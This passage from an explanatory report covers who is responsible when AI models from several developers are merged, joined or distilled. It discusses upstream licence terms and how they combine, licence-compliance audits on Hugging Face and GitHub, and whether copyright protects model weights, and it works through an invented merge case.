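# Who is responsible when AI models from several developers are combined

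## How models from several developers are combined, and who is involved

Many companies build AI models from models that others have made instead of training their own from scratch. A company can average the numbers inside two published models, attach one developer's image model to another's language model, or train a new model on answers from several existing ones. A combined model is a single model made in such a way from the models of two or more developers. If it breaches a licence, fails to comply with a regulation or contributes to an injury, several organisations were involved, and which of them is responsible depends on the body of law. It also depends largely on what the company that combined the models did.

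### Weights, base models and fine-tunes

A language model consists of an architecture, which fixes the sequence of calculations, and weights (or parameters), the numbers used in those calculations. Large models have billions of weights. In pretraining, a developer runs huge quantities of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little after each error. The result is a base model. Pretraining a large model takes about 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and several months on thousands of specialised chips, according to *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025). *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that few organisations can afford this, and the rest start from what those few release.

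A fine-tune is a copy of a base model whose weights a developer has changed by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as medical questions. An adapter has a similar effect but costs less to train, because the developer leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. For LoRA, a widely used kind of adapter, Duan and colleagues put the share of weights to train at 0.1% to 1%, and one chip can do the training. An adapter can't be used without a base model, and it works reliably only with the exact one it was trained on.

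### Merging weights

Weight merging makes one model by arithmetic on the weights of several. In its plainest form the modifier (the person or company that changes or combines other people's models) takes a weighted average:

θ = Σ wᵢθᵢ, with Σ wᵢ = 1

Here θᵢ is the full list of weights of parent model i, and wᵢ is that parent's share. If two parents have equal shares, and a given weight is 0.20 in one and 0.30 in the other, it becomes 0.25 in the merged model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the modifier needs no training data and that the merged model takes no more computation to run than either parent. The merged model does not keep the parents as separable parts. A merged weight of 0.25 could also have come from 0.10 and 0.40, so no one can tell from the merged file alone what went into it.

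Averaging the weights of parent models works only if they share an architecture and, in practice, a common base. A neural network's internal units can be reordered without changing what it computes, so two models trained independently keep similar abilities in different places, and averaging them mixes unrelated weights. Fine-tunes of one base keep its ordering and stay close to it, which limits the error that averaging can add. Song and Zheng show that the error of an equal average of two such models exceeds the parents' mean error by at most (K/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parents' weights and K measures how sharply the error can curve as the weights change.

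*Model Merging* (2026) treats a shared base model as a strict requirement. Song and Zheng are slightly less strict, because algorithms exist that realign the units of independently trained networks before averaging, but they consider merging across different architectures unsolved. This limit matters legally because when a modifier merges fine-tunes from two companies, a third upstream developer is usually involved, the one that trained the base model.

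Another common formula makes that third developer visible:

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

θ₀ stands for the weights of the shared base, so each bracket isolates what one fine-tuner changed, and λᵢ sets how strongly that change enters the result. If the λᵢ add up to 1, the base terms cancel and the formula is the weighted average again. They need not. A modifier can add every change at full strength (λᵢ = 1), or subtract one to weaken an unwanted ability. Here too the contributions run together into one set of numbers.

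The gains from merging are often small. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested six merging methods on four base models, with twelve publicly available fine-tunes of each, across 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic, the formula above, reliably beat the base and the individual fine-tunes, generally by less than 1%. The fine-tunes had overlapping or conflicting aims, which makes them harder to merge than specialist models with clearly separate skills, but they are also closer to what a company finds when it looks for models to download.

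The advantage of merging is that it takes little computing time. The German firm TNG Technology Consulting built a 671-billion-parameter model, R1T Chimera, in less than one hour of processor time, according to the firm's *New research paper on the "Assembly of Experts" for TNG's Chimera model* (2025). Within about two months of the model's release, one hosting service alone was using it to process over three billion tokens (word fragments) a day.

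*Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes how TNG built Chimera by taking the routed experts, blocks of weights that the model switches on selectively, whole from DeepSeek's R1 and the remaining weights from DeepSeek's V3-0324, rather than averaging everything. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) reports a similar operation on layers, stacking a slice of one model on a slice of another without averaging or further training. In merges of this kind, pieces of the parents survive intact, and anyone who has the parents can match each piece to its source, though neither parent is there in full. Chimera's parents all come from DeepSeek, so TNG is a modifier but its model is not a combined model in the sense used here. The same holds for Chimera's successor, which has three DeepSeek parents and which TNG released under the permissive MIT licence (TNG Technology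 Consulting, *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera*, 2025).

### Joining, distilling and calling several models

Models with different architectures cannot be averaged weight by weight, but a modifier can join them, usually to make a language model that accepts pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and the modifier trains a small connecting layer to convert those numbers into a form the language model can process. The lineage records assembled for *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) list Google's SigLIP2 encoder and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among the parents of Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B. The parents remain separate blocks with different jobs, but if the modifier continues training after joining them, the weights in both blocks drift from those the upstream developers released.

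In distillation, the modifier collects outputs from one or more existing models, the teachers, and trains another model, the student, to imitate those outputs. With several teachers, the modifier pools their outputs. The teachers can have any architecture, and their weights can be secret, because the modifier needs only their outputs. Distillation copies none of the teachers' weights into the student, but their behaviour can still carry over. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that students take on preferences of their teachers.

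Training on the outputs of other models is now so common that developers lose track of it. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) built a tool that uses published documentation to trace what shaped a model. For four model releases it found 1,060 documented dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps, including some the developers hadn't known about. One chain led from DR Tulu, an openly released research model, through a dataset to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The count includes models that only filtered or graded data, so not every dependency is a distillation. It is also a lower bound, because synthetic training data leaves little or no trace in the weights and the tool could find only documented dependencies. Hong and colleagues traced 15 model families by hand and found some reliance on closed models in all but one.

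A company can also leave the models unchanged and write software that calls several of them, for instance one to read a photograph, another to draft an answer and a third to check it. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that modern systems rarely call only one model. Each model keeps its own weights and supplier, so there is no combined model. The company can log which model produced which output, although a supplier that runs its model remotely may replace it without notice. A company that builds models into a product this way is an integrator, but not necessarily a modifier.

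### How common merges are

The best place to count is Hugging Face, the main site on which developers publish models for others to download. It had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). Wei and colleagues collected the site's records on 3 February 2026 and sorted the models that declare a parent:

| Type of derived model | Number |
|---|---|
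| Adapter | 270,177 |
| Fine-tune | 243,502 |
| Quantized (weights stored at lower precision) | 124,908 |
| Merge | 14,455 |

Merges make up about 2% of derived models. Duan and colleagues put the share at 4% in 2025, but they counted links between models, so each merge counted at least twice and each fine-tune once. This difference in method probably explains most of the gap between the two figures.

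Neither is a reliable measure of combined models. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the uploader lists a model's parents, and the site infers the type of relationship unless the uploader sets it. Nvidia's Eagle model therefore appears as a merge although it is a joined model. Merges with undeclared parents are left out, distillation has no category, and some merges combine models from a single developer. The largest gap is that a fine-tune of a merge counts only as a fine-tune. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that models often alternate between fine-tuning and merging, and that the people who share them rarely keep a machine-readable history. The share of models with a merge in their ancestry must be above 2%, and could be well above it.

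### The parties and the three questions

Upstream developers make the models, or parts of models, that go into the combined model. They include the base model's developer and the fine-tuners. The modifier combines these components. An integrator builds the result into a product or service, and a deployer uses it in its own activities; often one company does both. A hosting site such as Hugging Face distributes the files and displays whatever licence the uploader selected. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, note that uploaders write most of this documentation by hand, which results in errors and omissions. The last party is the injured person, who may have a contract with the deployer or with nobody in the chain.

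None of the companies involved has full information about the combined model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes this problem for a single upstream model. A developer who modifies the model can increase its risk by adding capabilities or weakening safeguards, but may know too little about the original to notice. The upstream developer, in turn, cannot foresee every change that others will make. Merging models adds a further difficulty, because the developers who fine-tuned them may not know of each other.

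Responsibility involves three questions. The first is what the modifier owes its licensors, the upstream developers whose terms came with the weights. This depends partly on whether the new model contains or derives from their material. The second is what each company owes regulators, who consider the model's size, how much it was changed and how the system is used. The third is who must compensate an injured person, which depends on whether a product was defective or a company was careless, and on who made or supplied what. Answering one does not settle the others. A modifier can breach a licence even if its model is safe, and a company can meet every regulatory duty and still have its model cause an injury.

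### The worked example

The same invented case serves for every body of law.

| Party | What it does | Training compute | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Trains a base model | 9.0×10^24 FLOP | Its own custom "community" licence |
| Q | Fine-tunes P's model | 0.8×10^24 FLOP | Labels the result Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence |
| R | Fine-tunes P's model | 0.7×10^24 FLOP | Non-commercial use only |
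| M, a German company | Merges Q's and R's models | Close to none | Sells the result to D |
| D | Builds M's model into a repair-advice assistant | None | Offers the assistant to its customers |

One of D's customers asks the assistant how to wire an appliance. The advice is wrong, the customer follows it, and is injured.

M uses a plain average with equal shares. Because Q and R started from the same base, M's model can be written in two ways that give identical numbers:

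θ_M = ½θ_Q + ½θ_R = θ_P + ½(θ_Q − θ_P) + ½(θ_R − θ_P)

The version on the right shows that P's weights are in M's model even if M never downloaded anything from P. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so most of the model M sells is P's work.

Counting P's pretraining, Q's model took 9.8×10^24 FLOP to train and R's took 9.7×10^24. Both are just under 10^25, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk and imposes extra duties. M's model draws on all three training runs, which total 10.5×10^24 FLOP with P's counted once, just over that level. M's own contribution was to average the weights, which takes about three operations per weight. If P's model has 100 billion weights, M performed about 3×10^11 operations, about 30 trillion times fewer than P.

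## What the upstream licences require of a combined model

M has obligations to three upstream developers because each licensed its weights on conditions. P's licence matters as much as Q's and R's because P's weights are in both fine-tunes. To find out whether it may sell the merged model, M has to read all three licences and work out what they allow together. A court might not enforce every term.

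### The licences in use in late 2026

Several large developers moved from their own licences to Apache 2.0 during 2026. According to *Gemma 4* (2026), the models Google published in April are the first in the Gemma family under that licence. Tencent (2026) released its Hy3 language model on the same terms in July, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists Apache 2.0 for a model from August.

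Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has instead tightened its licence terms. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compares its last two licences. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used the MIT licence with an added paragraph requiring very large businesses to display the model's name. The July 2026 licence for Kimi K3 no longer mentions MIT and requires some companies to sign a separate agreement first.

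A new licence covers only the models released with it. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* still govern the Gemma models before Gemma 4. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) governs the newest Llama model. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* entry lists a Tencent language model from July 2025 under Tencent's older community licence. These older licences matter especially to modifiers, because merging needs fine-tunes, which take time to accumulate. When Google announced Gemma 4, developers had published over 100,000 variants of Gemma, nearly all based on models under the older terms.

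| Licence | Example | Duties when distributing a combined model | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Gemma 4, Hy3, Muse Glimmer | Pass on the licence and notices, state changes | None |
| MIT | TNG's R1T2 Chimera | Keep the copyright and permission notice | None |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 | Keep the notice; above a size threshold, display "Kimi K3" | Separate agreement for larger model-hosting businesses |
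| Llama 4 Community | Llama 4 | Pass on the licence and a notice, display "Built with Llama", begin the model's name with "Llama" | Use policy; user-number threshold; no rights for EU companies |
| Gemma Terms | Gemma before version 4 | Pass on the terms, a notice and the use restrictions; mark changed files | Prohibited-use policy |
| OpenRAIL-M | Stable Diffusion (a variant) | Pass on the licence and the use restrictions, mark changed files | List of banned uses |
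| Tencent Hunyuan Community | HunyuanImage 3.0 | Pass on the licence, a notice and the use restrictions; mark changed files | Not in the EU, UK or South Korea; user-number threshold; no improving of other models |
| Non-commercial (CC BY-NC and custom texts) | Hunyuan 3D | Usually attribution | No commercial use |
| Copyleft (GPL-3.0, CC BY-SA) | Various fine-tunes | Release the result under the same licence | None |

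### Thresholds, territories and banned uses

The permissive licences, Apache and MIT, rarely cause trouble for a company that modifies a model. The company can put its own version under different terms, as FOSSA, a vendor of licence-checking software, notes for Apache, but it must keep the original notices.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* licence begins with nearly the same grant as MIT, including the right to "merge", but adds two conditions. A company must display "Kimi K3" in any commercial product built on the model that has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. A company also needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use if it offers "Model as a Service" and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million from all sources over twelve months. "Model as a Service" means giving customers access to a model and real control over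 its inputs, parameters or training data. A large manufacturer would therefore need Moonshot AI's consent to open a small hosting service for a merge of K3 fine-tunes, but not to build the same merge into a feature of one of its own products.

Meta requires a company to get special permission to use Llama 4 if all its products together had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release in April 2025. A company that passed that figure later doesn't need special permission.

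The more serious limit for European companies is in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. Meta grants no rights in multimodal Llama 4 models, which accept images as well as text, to a company whose principal place of business is in the EU. Meta's *Llama 4* page describes the whole family as natively multimodal, so a German modifier has no licence to merge fine-tunes of any Llama 4 model. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may build a product on these models and distribute it in the EU. Even a subsidiary of a European company may do this, provided the European affiliate takes no part in the development or distribution.

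Tencent's exclusion depends on where someone uses the model, not on where the company is based. Tencent (2025) licenses HunyuanImage 3.0 only outside the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and forbids anyone to use the model, its derivatives or its outputs within those three territories. So an American company may sell German customers a product containing Llama 4, but not one containing HunyuanImage 3.0. Tencent also sets a user threshold of 100 million, which is lower than Meta's.

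Open & Responsible AI Licenses (OpenRAIL) allow commercial use and modification but ban a list of uses, and the bans must be passed on with the model. BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the BLOOM language model, wrote a version that any developer can use. Its thirteen bans include medical advice and fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. Anyone who modifies the model must write the bans into every agreement for distributing a derivative, and must require their own users to comply. Google's older Gemma terms have the same structure, with a different list. Both count remote access as distribution, so if P had used either, D would have to bind the customers of its repair assistant to the restrictions even though they never receive any weights.

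The BigScience licence requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. This clause fits merged models badly, because updating a source model does not change a model already merged from it, and the modifier would have to merge again. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, reports that some developers objected to the clause for a different reason, the burden of constant updates, and that a later variant, OpenRAIL++-M, omits it.

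Some developers use a standard non-commercial licence such as Creative Commons' CC BY-NC, which excludes uses primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment. Others write their own, as Tencent (2024) did for Hunyuan 3D. Copyleft, or share-alike, licences allow commercial use, but anyone who distributes a derivative must put it under the same licence.

### What counts as a derivative

Most of the heavier duties apply to derivatives of the licensed model. No licence in the table sets a minimum share that a parent model must contribute before the combined model counts as a derivative. The method used to combine the models matters much more than each parent's share.

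SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* text defines a derivative work as one "based on (or derived from)" the original, with changes that amount to an original work of authorship. Averaged weights meet the first part of this definition, since each is calculated partly from the original's weights. Whether they meet the second is less certain, because averaging two files involves little authorship. This makes little difference to the modifier's obligations, because a merge that adds nothing original is still an altered copy of the parents, and Apache's conditions also cover copies.

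The Apache licence's definition of a derivative work excludes works that "remain separable" from the original or merely link to its interfaces. Software that calls several unchanged models falls within this exclusion, but it is less clear whether a joined model does. If a company leaves an image encoder's weights unchanged and trains only the connecting layer, it can argue that the encoder remains separable. That argument is weaker if the company also trains the encoder as part of the joined model. In either case, the company distributes the encoder's weights, so it must pass on the notices.

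The MIT licence does not define derivative works and requires its notice to be included with "substantial portions" of the original. The Kimi K3 and Llama 4 licences refer to derivative works without defining them, which leaves the meaning to copyright law. Creative Commons licences cover only adaptations that need permission under copyright. Under all of these licences, a student model is hard to classify as a derivative of its teacher, because it contains none of the teacher's weights.

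Meta has a separate rule for student models. Anyone who uses Llama 4 or its outputs to create or improve another model must begin that model's name with "Llama" when distributing it. Meta's FAQ gives the example of a developer who trains its own model on a synthetic dataset generated with Llama. That model might contain no part of Llama, so it needs the name but not the "Built with Llama" display. The Llama 3 licence was stricter and barred developers from using the model's outputs "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 3 and its derivatives. Meta has allowed such training since Llama 3.1. A modifier who pools outputs from several Llama versions therefore has to check each version number, since outputs from Llama 3 are enough to put it in breach.

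Other developers define "derivative" itself broadly. BigScience includes any model created by transferring patterns from the original's weights, activations (the values inside the network as it runs) or outputs so that the new model performs similarly. It gives distillation and training on synthetic data as examples. Google and Tencent adopted nearly the same wording, as did the OpenAtom Model License, according to ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of licence texts.

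Under this definition, whether a model is a derivative depends partly on the developer's purpose. If a developer has Gemma 3 answer 100,000 questions and trains a student model to answer as Gemma does, the student is a derivative and the Gemma terms apply to it. If the developer only uses Gemma to remove bad examples from a dataset, the new model probably isn't a derivative, because the developer didn't intend it to behave like Gemma.

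Tencent's licence forbids developers to use Hunyuan or its outputs to improve any other AI model, except Hunyuan's own derivatives. A model trained to imitate Hunyuan counts as a derivative, so developers may train one if they accept Tencent's terms for it. They may not use Hunyuan's outputs to train a model that doesn't imitate Hunyuan, because that model is not a derivative. It is less clear whether they may merge Hunyuan with another model. The merged model is a work based on Hunyuan and so seems to qualify for the exception, but Tencent could argue that the developer used Hunyuan to improve the other model.

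| Licence | Model with averaged weights | Student trained on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, MIT | Covered, with notice duties only | Not covered |
| Kimi K3 | Covered | Unclear, probably not covered |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Covered | Naming rule only |
| Llama 2, Llama 3 | Covered | Forbidden, except to improve Llama itself |
| Gemma before version 4, OpenRAIL-M | Covered | Covered if meant to perform similarly |
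| Tencent Hunyuan Community | Covered, if the ban on improving other models allows the merge | Covered if meant to perform similarly, otherwise forbidden |
| GPL-3.0, Creative Commons | Covered as far as copyright protects weights | Probably not covered |

A broad definition in a licence doesn't bind everyone who trains on a model's outputs. A contributor to *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, points out that someone who downloads the weights can accept the licence as a contract, but someone who only collects published outputs may never have seen it.

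### How the terms add up

If a combined model is a derivative of several parents, each parent's licence applies to the whole of it. Let Aᵢ be the set of uses that licence i allows and Cᵢ the set of conditions it imposes. For a model with n parents:

A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

C = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

The modifier may do only what every licence allows, and must meet the conditions of all of them. Suppose an American company joins a speech encoder under BigScience's OpenRAIL-M licence to Llama 4. It has to supply both licences, mark the files it changed, display "Built with Llama", put "Llama" first in the model's name and pass on BigScience's bans. It also has to follow both licensors' lists of prohibited uses. Meta forbids only the unauthorized or unlicensed practice of medicine, so a hospital with the necessary authorisations could use Llama 4 by itself to advise patients. It couldn't use the combined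 model for this, because BigScience bans medical advice altogether.

A parent model's licence applies however small the parent's share of the merged model. A modifier who lowers a non-commercial parent's weight in the average from 50% to 5% still distributes a model derived from it. The ban on commercial use covers the whole merged model, because the other 95% can't be separated out and sold.

If a licensee breaches the older Gemma terms, Google may end the licence, and the licensee must then delete its copies of Gemma and all derivatives. Deleting a merged model also removes the other parents' contributions to it. The licensee keeps its rights in those other parents but would need to make a new merge without Gemma. If they were all Gemma fine-tunes, it would have nothing left to merge.

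Some licence conditions cannot be met together. For example, a modifier might merge two fine-tunes of an Apache-licensed base, one under GPL-3.0 and the other under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, a non-commercial, share-alike licence. GPL-3.0 requires the modifier to release the merge under GPL-3.0 and add no further restrictions, while the Creative Commons licence requires terms that keep the ban on commercial use. No licence satisfies both, so the modifier may not distribute the merge, even free of charge, but can still experiment with it privately for non-commercial purposes.

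Some pairs of share-alike licences are compatible. Creative Commons accepts GPL-3.0 as a licence for adaptations of CC BY-SA 4.0 material, so a modifier can combine material under the two licences and release the result under GPL-3.0. OpenRAIL and GPL-3.0 conflict, because OpenRAIL's list of banned uses is a further restriction, which the GPL prohibits. Nadeem's *Legal Compliance in AI Models* reports this conflict in a test case that combined BLOOM with other models, including one under GPL-3.0. The paper also concludes that a company must publish source code if it merely runs the GPL model as an online service. This is doubtful, because that duty comes from a different licence, the Affero GPL.

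Base licences conflict mainly in joined and distilled models, whose parents can come from unrelated families. The parents of an averaged model normally share one base and its licence, so any conflict comes from terms that the fine-tuners added. Duan and colleagues reviewed the clauses of the most widely adopted licences and concluded that developers fall into noncompliance because the licences differ and there is no common standard for choosing one.

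### Why a modifier cannot relicense what it never received

A developer can only license rights that it holds. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face*, an industry research firm's analysis of about 2.9 million models, gives the example of models that developers trained using Llama and labelled as Apache-licensed. It objects that "you may not convey rights you yourself do not have". This is right for a fine-tune of Llama, which contains Meta's weights, but too broad for a model trained only on the outputs of Llama 3.1 or a later version. Meta requires the name of such a model to begin with "Llama" but does not claim to choose its licence.

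Owning the fine-tune does not change this. Under the Llama 4 licence, the developer of a derivative owns it, as between that developer and Meta, but subject to Meta's ownership of the original. Similarly, a translator can own a translation and still need the novelist's permission to publish it.

Licences differ in how a company that receives a modified model gets permission to use the original. *Licence Profile*, a law-journal article on the text of Apache 2.0, explains that the licence includes a right to sublicense. A company that modifies an Apache-licensed model can therefore pass on rights in the original, within the limits of what it received. Meta's grant for Llama is non-transferable and doesn't mention sublicensing, so someone who receives a Llama fine-tune has to get permission for the Llama part from Meta, which offers it to anyone eligible who accepts the agreement.

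Developers can make licence terms stricter along the chain but not looser. A company may fine-tune an Apache-licensed model and sell the result for research use only, but it may not release a research-only model under Apache. OpenRAIL follows the same rule. The RAIL Initiative states that developers can't redistribute derivatives under an open-source licence, because such licences allow no restrictions on the field of use. Copyleft licences don't let the modifier make the terms stricter either.

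Sublicensing can also stop a licence's duties from reaching later users. In *Notice requirement for model output*, a comment on a draft model licence, the lawyer Chestek (2025) observed that the draft placed its duties on "You", the direct licensee, but allowed that licensee to sublicense. A sublicensee could then use the model lawfully without owing those duties. BigScience deals with this by requiring each distributor to include the use restrictions in its own agreements.

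According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its own larger model, Muse. Because Meta owned the teacher, it needed nobody's permission for the distillation and could choose to release the student under Apache. A modifier that works with other companies' models rarely has this freedom.

RedMonk found no licence on almost 70% of the models on Hugging Face. If copyright protects the weights, the default without a licence is that others may not copy or change them. Someone who modifies a fine-tune of Llama that has no licence file has Meta's permission for the base model but no permission for what the fine-tuner added.

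### The worked example

P's community licence is hypothetical, and we assume that it follows the Llama 4 licence but covers a text-only model and has no EU exclusion. The licence allows commercial use and derivatives. Anyone who distributes a derivative must include P's licence and notice, display "Built with P", begin the derivative's name with "P" and follow P's use policy. Using any part of the weights counts as accepting these terms.

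Q labelled its fine-tune Apache 2.0. That label covers whatever rights Q has in its own changes, θ_Q − θ_P, but not θ_P, which Q had no right to license. Q also broke P's licence if it left out the licence text, the notice and the name. M is still bound by P's terms, even if it relied on Q's label in good faith, because P never gave the permission stated in the label.

M can correct this part without asking anyone. P offers its licence to anyone who accepts it, so M can accept it, restore the missing licence and notice, rename its model and add the display. M can also add the Apache licence text and notices for Q's changes.

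R's condition is different, because M cannot meet it and still sell the model. P's licence lets fine-tuners set their own terms for what they add, so R was entitled to exclude commercial use. R's licence forbids M's sale to D because the sale is commercial. Depending on how R worded the restriction, M may have breached it even before the sale, by merging the models to build a product. D has no right to use R's changes in its business either, because M had no commercial rights in them to pass on.

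M could ask R for a commercial licence. It could also take R's contribution out again, provided it still has P's and R's weights:

θ_M − ½(θ_R − θ_P) = ½θ_P + ½θ_Q

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if M had never downloaded R's model and had averaged only P's and Q's. M could sell this model under P's and Q's licences. The subtraction does not undo the earlier breach, and the new model lacks whatever R's fine-tuning had added.

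Suppose instead that M replaces R's model with another developer's fine-tune under an Apache label. The replacement must also be a fine-tune of P's base to average well with Q's model, so its label, like Q's, covers only its developer's changes. M may now sell to D. M must still meet P's requirements on the licence copy, the notice, the display and the name, and comply with P's use policy, even though both models it downloaded had an Apache label. D must show "Built with P" in connection with its assistant. If P's policy repeats Meta's rule on disclosure, D must also tell its customers about any known dangers of the system, which could include unreliable advice on wiring.

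M is free of P's conditions only if the base model is also under Apache, as Gemma 4 and Hy3 are. All three licences then require little more than notices, and M can sell the merged model under its own commercial terms. If P had instead copied Llama 4's exclusion of EU companies into the base model's licence, M would have no right to merge the fine-tunes, whatever licences they were labelled with. If P had used Tencent's territorial clause, even moving M to the United States would not be enough, because D still could not offer the assistant to customers in the EU.

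## Whether the licences are followed and can be enforced

Researchers who compared the licences of a very large number of published models found that terms often disappear when one developer builds on another's work. Licensors have rarely sued over this, partly because copyright may not protect model weights, and without copyright a licence binds far fewer people.

### What the audits found

In the audit closest to M's situation, Stalnaker and colleagues collected the records of 760,460 models on Hugging Face and found 274,104 links between a parent model and a model derived from it. The two models had different licence labels in 66,460 of these links (24%). In 55% of these mismatches, both models were licensed but had no licence in common, and in another 29%, only the parent had a licence.

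A model can carry a different licence label from its parent without breaching the parent's licence. For example, Apache 2.0 allows a change to CC BY-NC, which occurred in 7,427 cases. The most common change, from CC BY-NC to Apache 2.0 (11,001 cases), is a breach unless the developer owned the parent model or had separate permission.

The same study found 48 models labelled with both Apache 2.0 and CC BY-NC. The most downloaded was a compressed copy of a merge with one parent under each licence, and the merge's uploader had listed both. Hugging Face's metadata can't show whether users must follow both licences or may choose one. Anyone who assumes they may choose Apache 2.0 will wrongly conclude that commercial use is allowed.

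Many models did not follow Meta's naming rule either. Of 3,335 models labelled with the Llama 3 licence, 473 (14.2%) had names beginning with "llama3". That figure may be too low, because a literal search would miss a name such as "Llama-3-8B". But 27% of the names did not contain "llama" at all.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) at Queen's University in Canada traced models into software on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They gathered records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, then searched GitHub for the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". By analysing the code, they confirmed that 136,375 repositories load at least one of these models. Of 362,424 links between a model and a repository, they classed 128,568 (35.5%) as licence violations. In about 85% of the violations, the model had a machine-learning licence, such as Llama's or OpenRAIL,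 and the repository had a permissive one.

The 35.5% rate depends heavily on Jewitt and colleagues' assumption that an application must include the terms of a machine-learning licence even if its own code is under a different licence. The rate fell to 3.2% when they applied the compatibility rules of the EU's licensing tool, which does not cover machine-learning licences, and to 1.1% with an earlier study's rules. Their assumption is reasonable for a repository that contains the weights. But they also counted programs that only fetch the model when someone runs them, and a developer can put such a program under MIT without relicensing the model. The 35.5% figure therefore probably overestimates actual breaches.

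In July 2026 the group published *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), which traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. It found that 62.3% of them included at least one item with no declared licence. Where all three items had a known licence, 37.5% of chains lost at least one type of licence along the way. Permissive labels were kept from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while each type with heavier obligations was kept less than 7% of the time.

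The study could include only models that name their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and it compared licence labels rather than the licence texts. It also counts the share-alike term as lost whenever a model lacks its dataset's share-alike label, although it is unsettled whether a dataset's licence binds models trained on that dataset.

A model with a correct permissive label can still lack the documents that should come with it. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). Licence-detection software found the full licence text with 4.2% of the models, and both the text and a copyright notice with 3.2%. Among applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both. Large companies did no better than the models overall. Of 462 datasets and models from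 15 of the most followed organisations, seven had both.

The authors warn that reuse of the other models may fall outside the licence. This seems too pessimistic where the owner of the weights chose the label. Apache 2.0's requirement to supply the licence text applies to people who redistribute someone else's work, and a court could well read an owner's "Apache 2.0" label as permission on those terms. The missing files matter more further down the chain, because M cannot pass on a notice that Q never included.

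All these audits start from what developers declare, so they miss parent models that developers conceal. They also can't show whether a developer had separate permission. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that checks a description of how a model was made against encoded licence rules. One of its examples is MixLoRA, a model labelled Apache 2.0 whose developers fine-tuned Llama 2 on a dataset under CC BY-NC. The tool can find conflicts between different kinds of licence that ordinary software licence checkers miss, but only if the description is complete.

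Duan and colleagues describe the same problem in real repositories. They distinguish between conflicts among licences, copyleft violations, and software licences applied to models they don't fit. They argue that breaches spread to later models and are hard to repair because developers don't know everything their models depend on. Tests can sometimes show which earlier models a model was built from when the records omit this.

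### The dispute over Cursor and Kimi

Companies have so far tended to settle such problems without going to court. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 was under a modified MIT licence that required attribution for large-scale commercial use. In March 2026 Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, was criticised for building its Composer 2 feature on Kimi K2.5 without attribution. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* put Anysphere's value at $29.3 billion and recorded no lawsuit as of that month.

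According to *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, and not directly from Moonshot AI. Moonshot AI called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership" and expressed support for open models. That ended the public dispute between the two companies but did not settle whether Cursor had been required to give attribution. If a separate agreement covered Cursor's use, the conditions of the public licence may not have applied.

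Composer 2 had one known upstream developer, so it is not a combined model in the sense used here. Cursor's arrangement resembles M's because both obtained a model through an intermediary. But M has no statement from P that its use was authorised.

### Whether copyright protects weights

If P has copyright in its weights, it can act against anyone who copies them without permission, including companies it has never dealt with. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US copyright does not protect weights in most cases, mainly because US law requires a human author. The US Copyright Office registers a work only if a person had creative control over it and formed its expression. A developer chooses the data and the training method, but the training process sets the individual weights. Henderson and Lemley compare this to writing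 a prompt for an image generator, which the Office usually considers too little control to make someone the picture's author.

Their second reason is that weights are functional. US copyright law excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and weights mainly determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.

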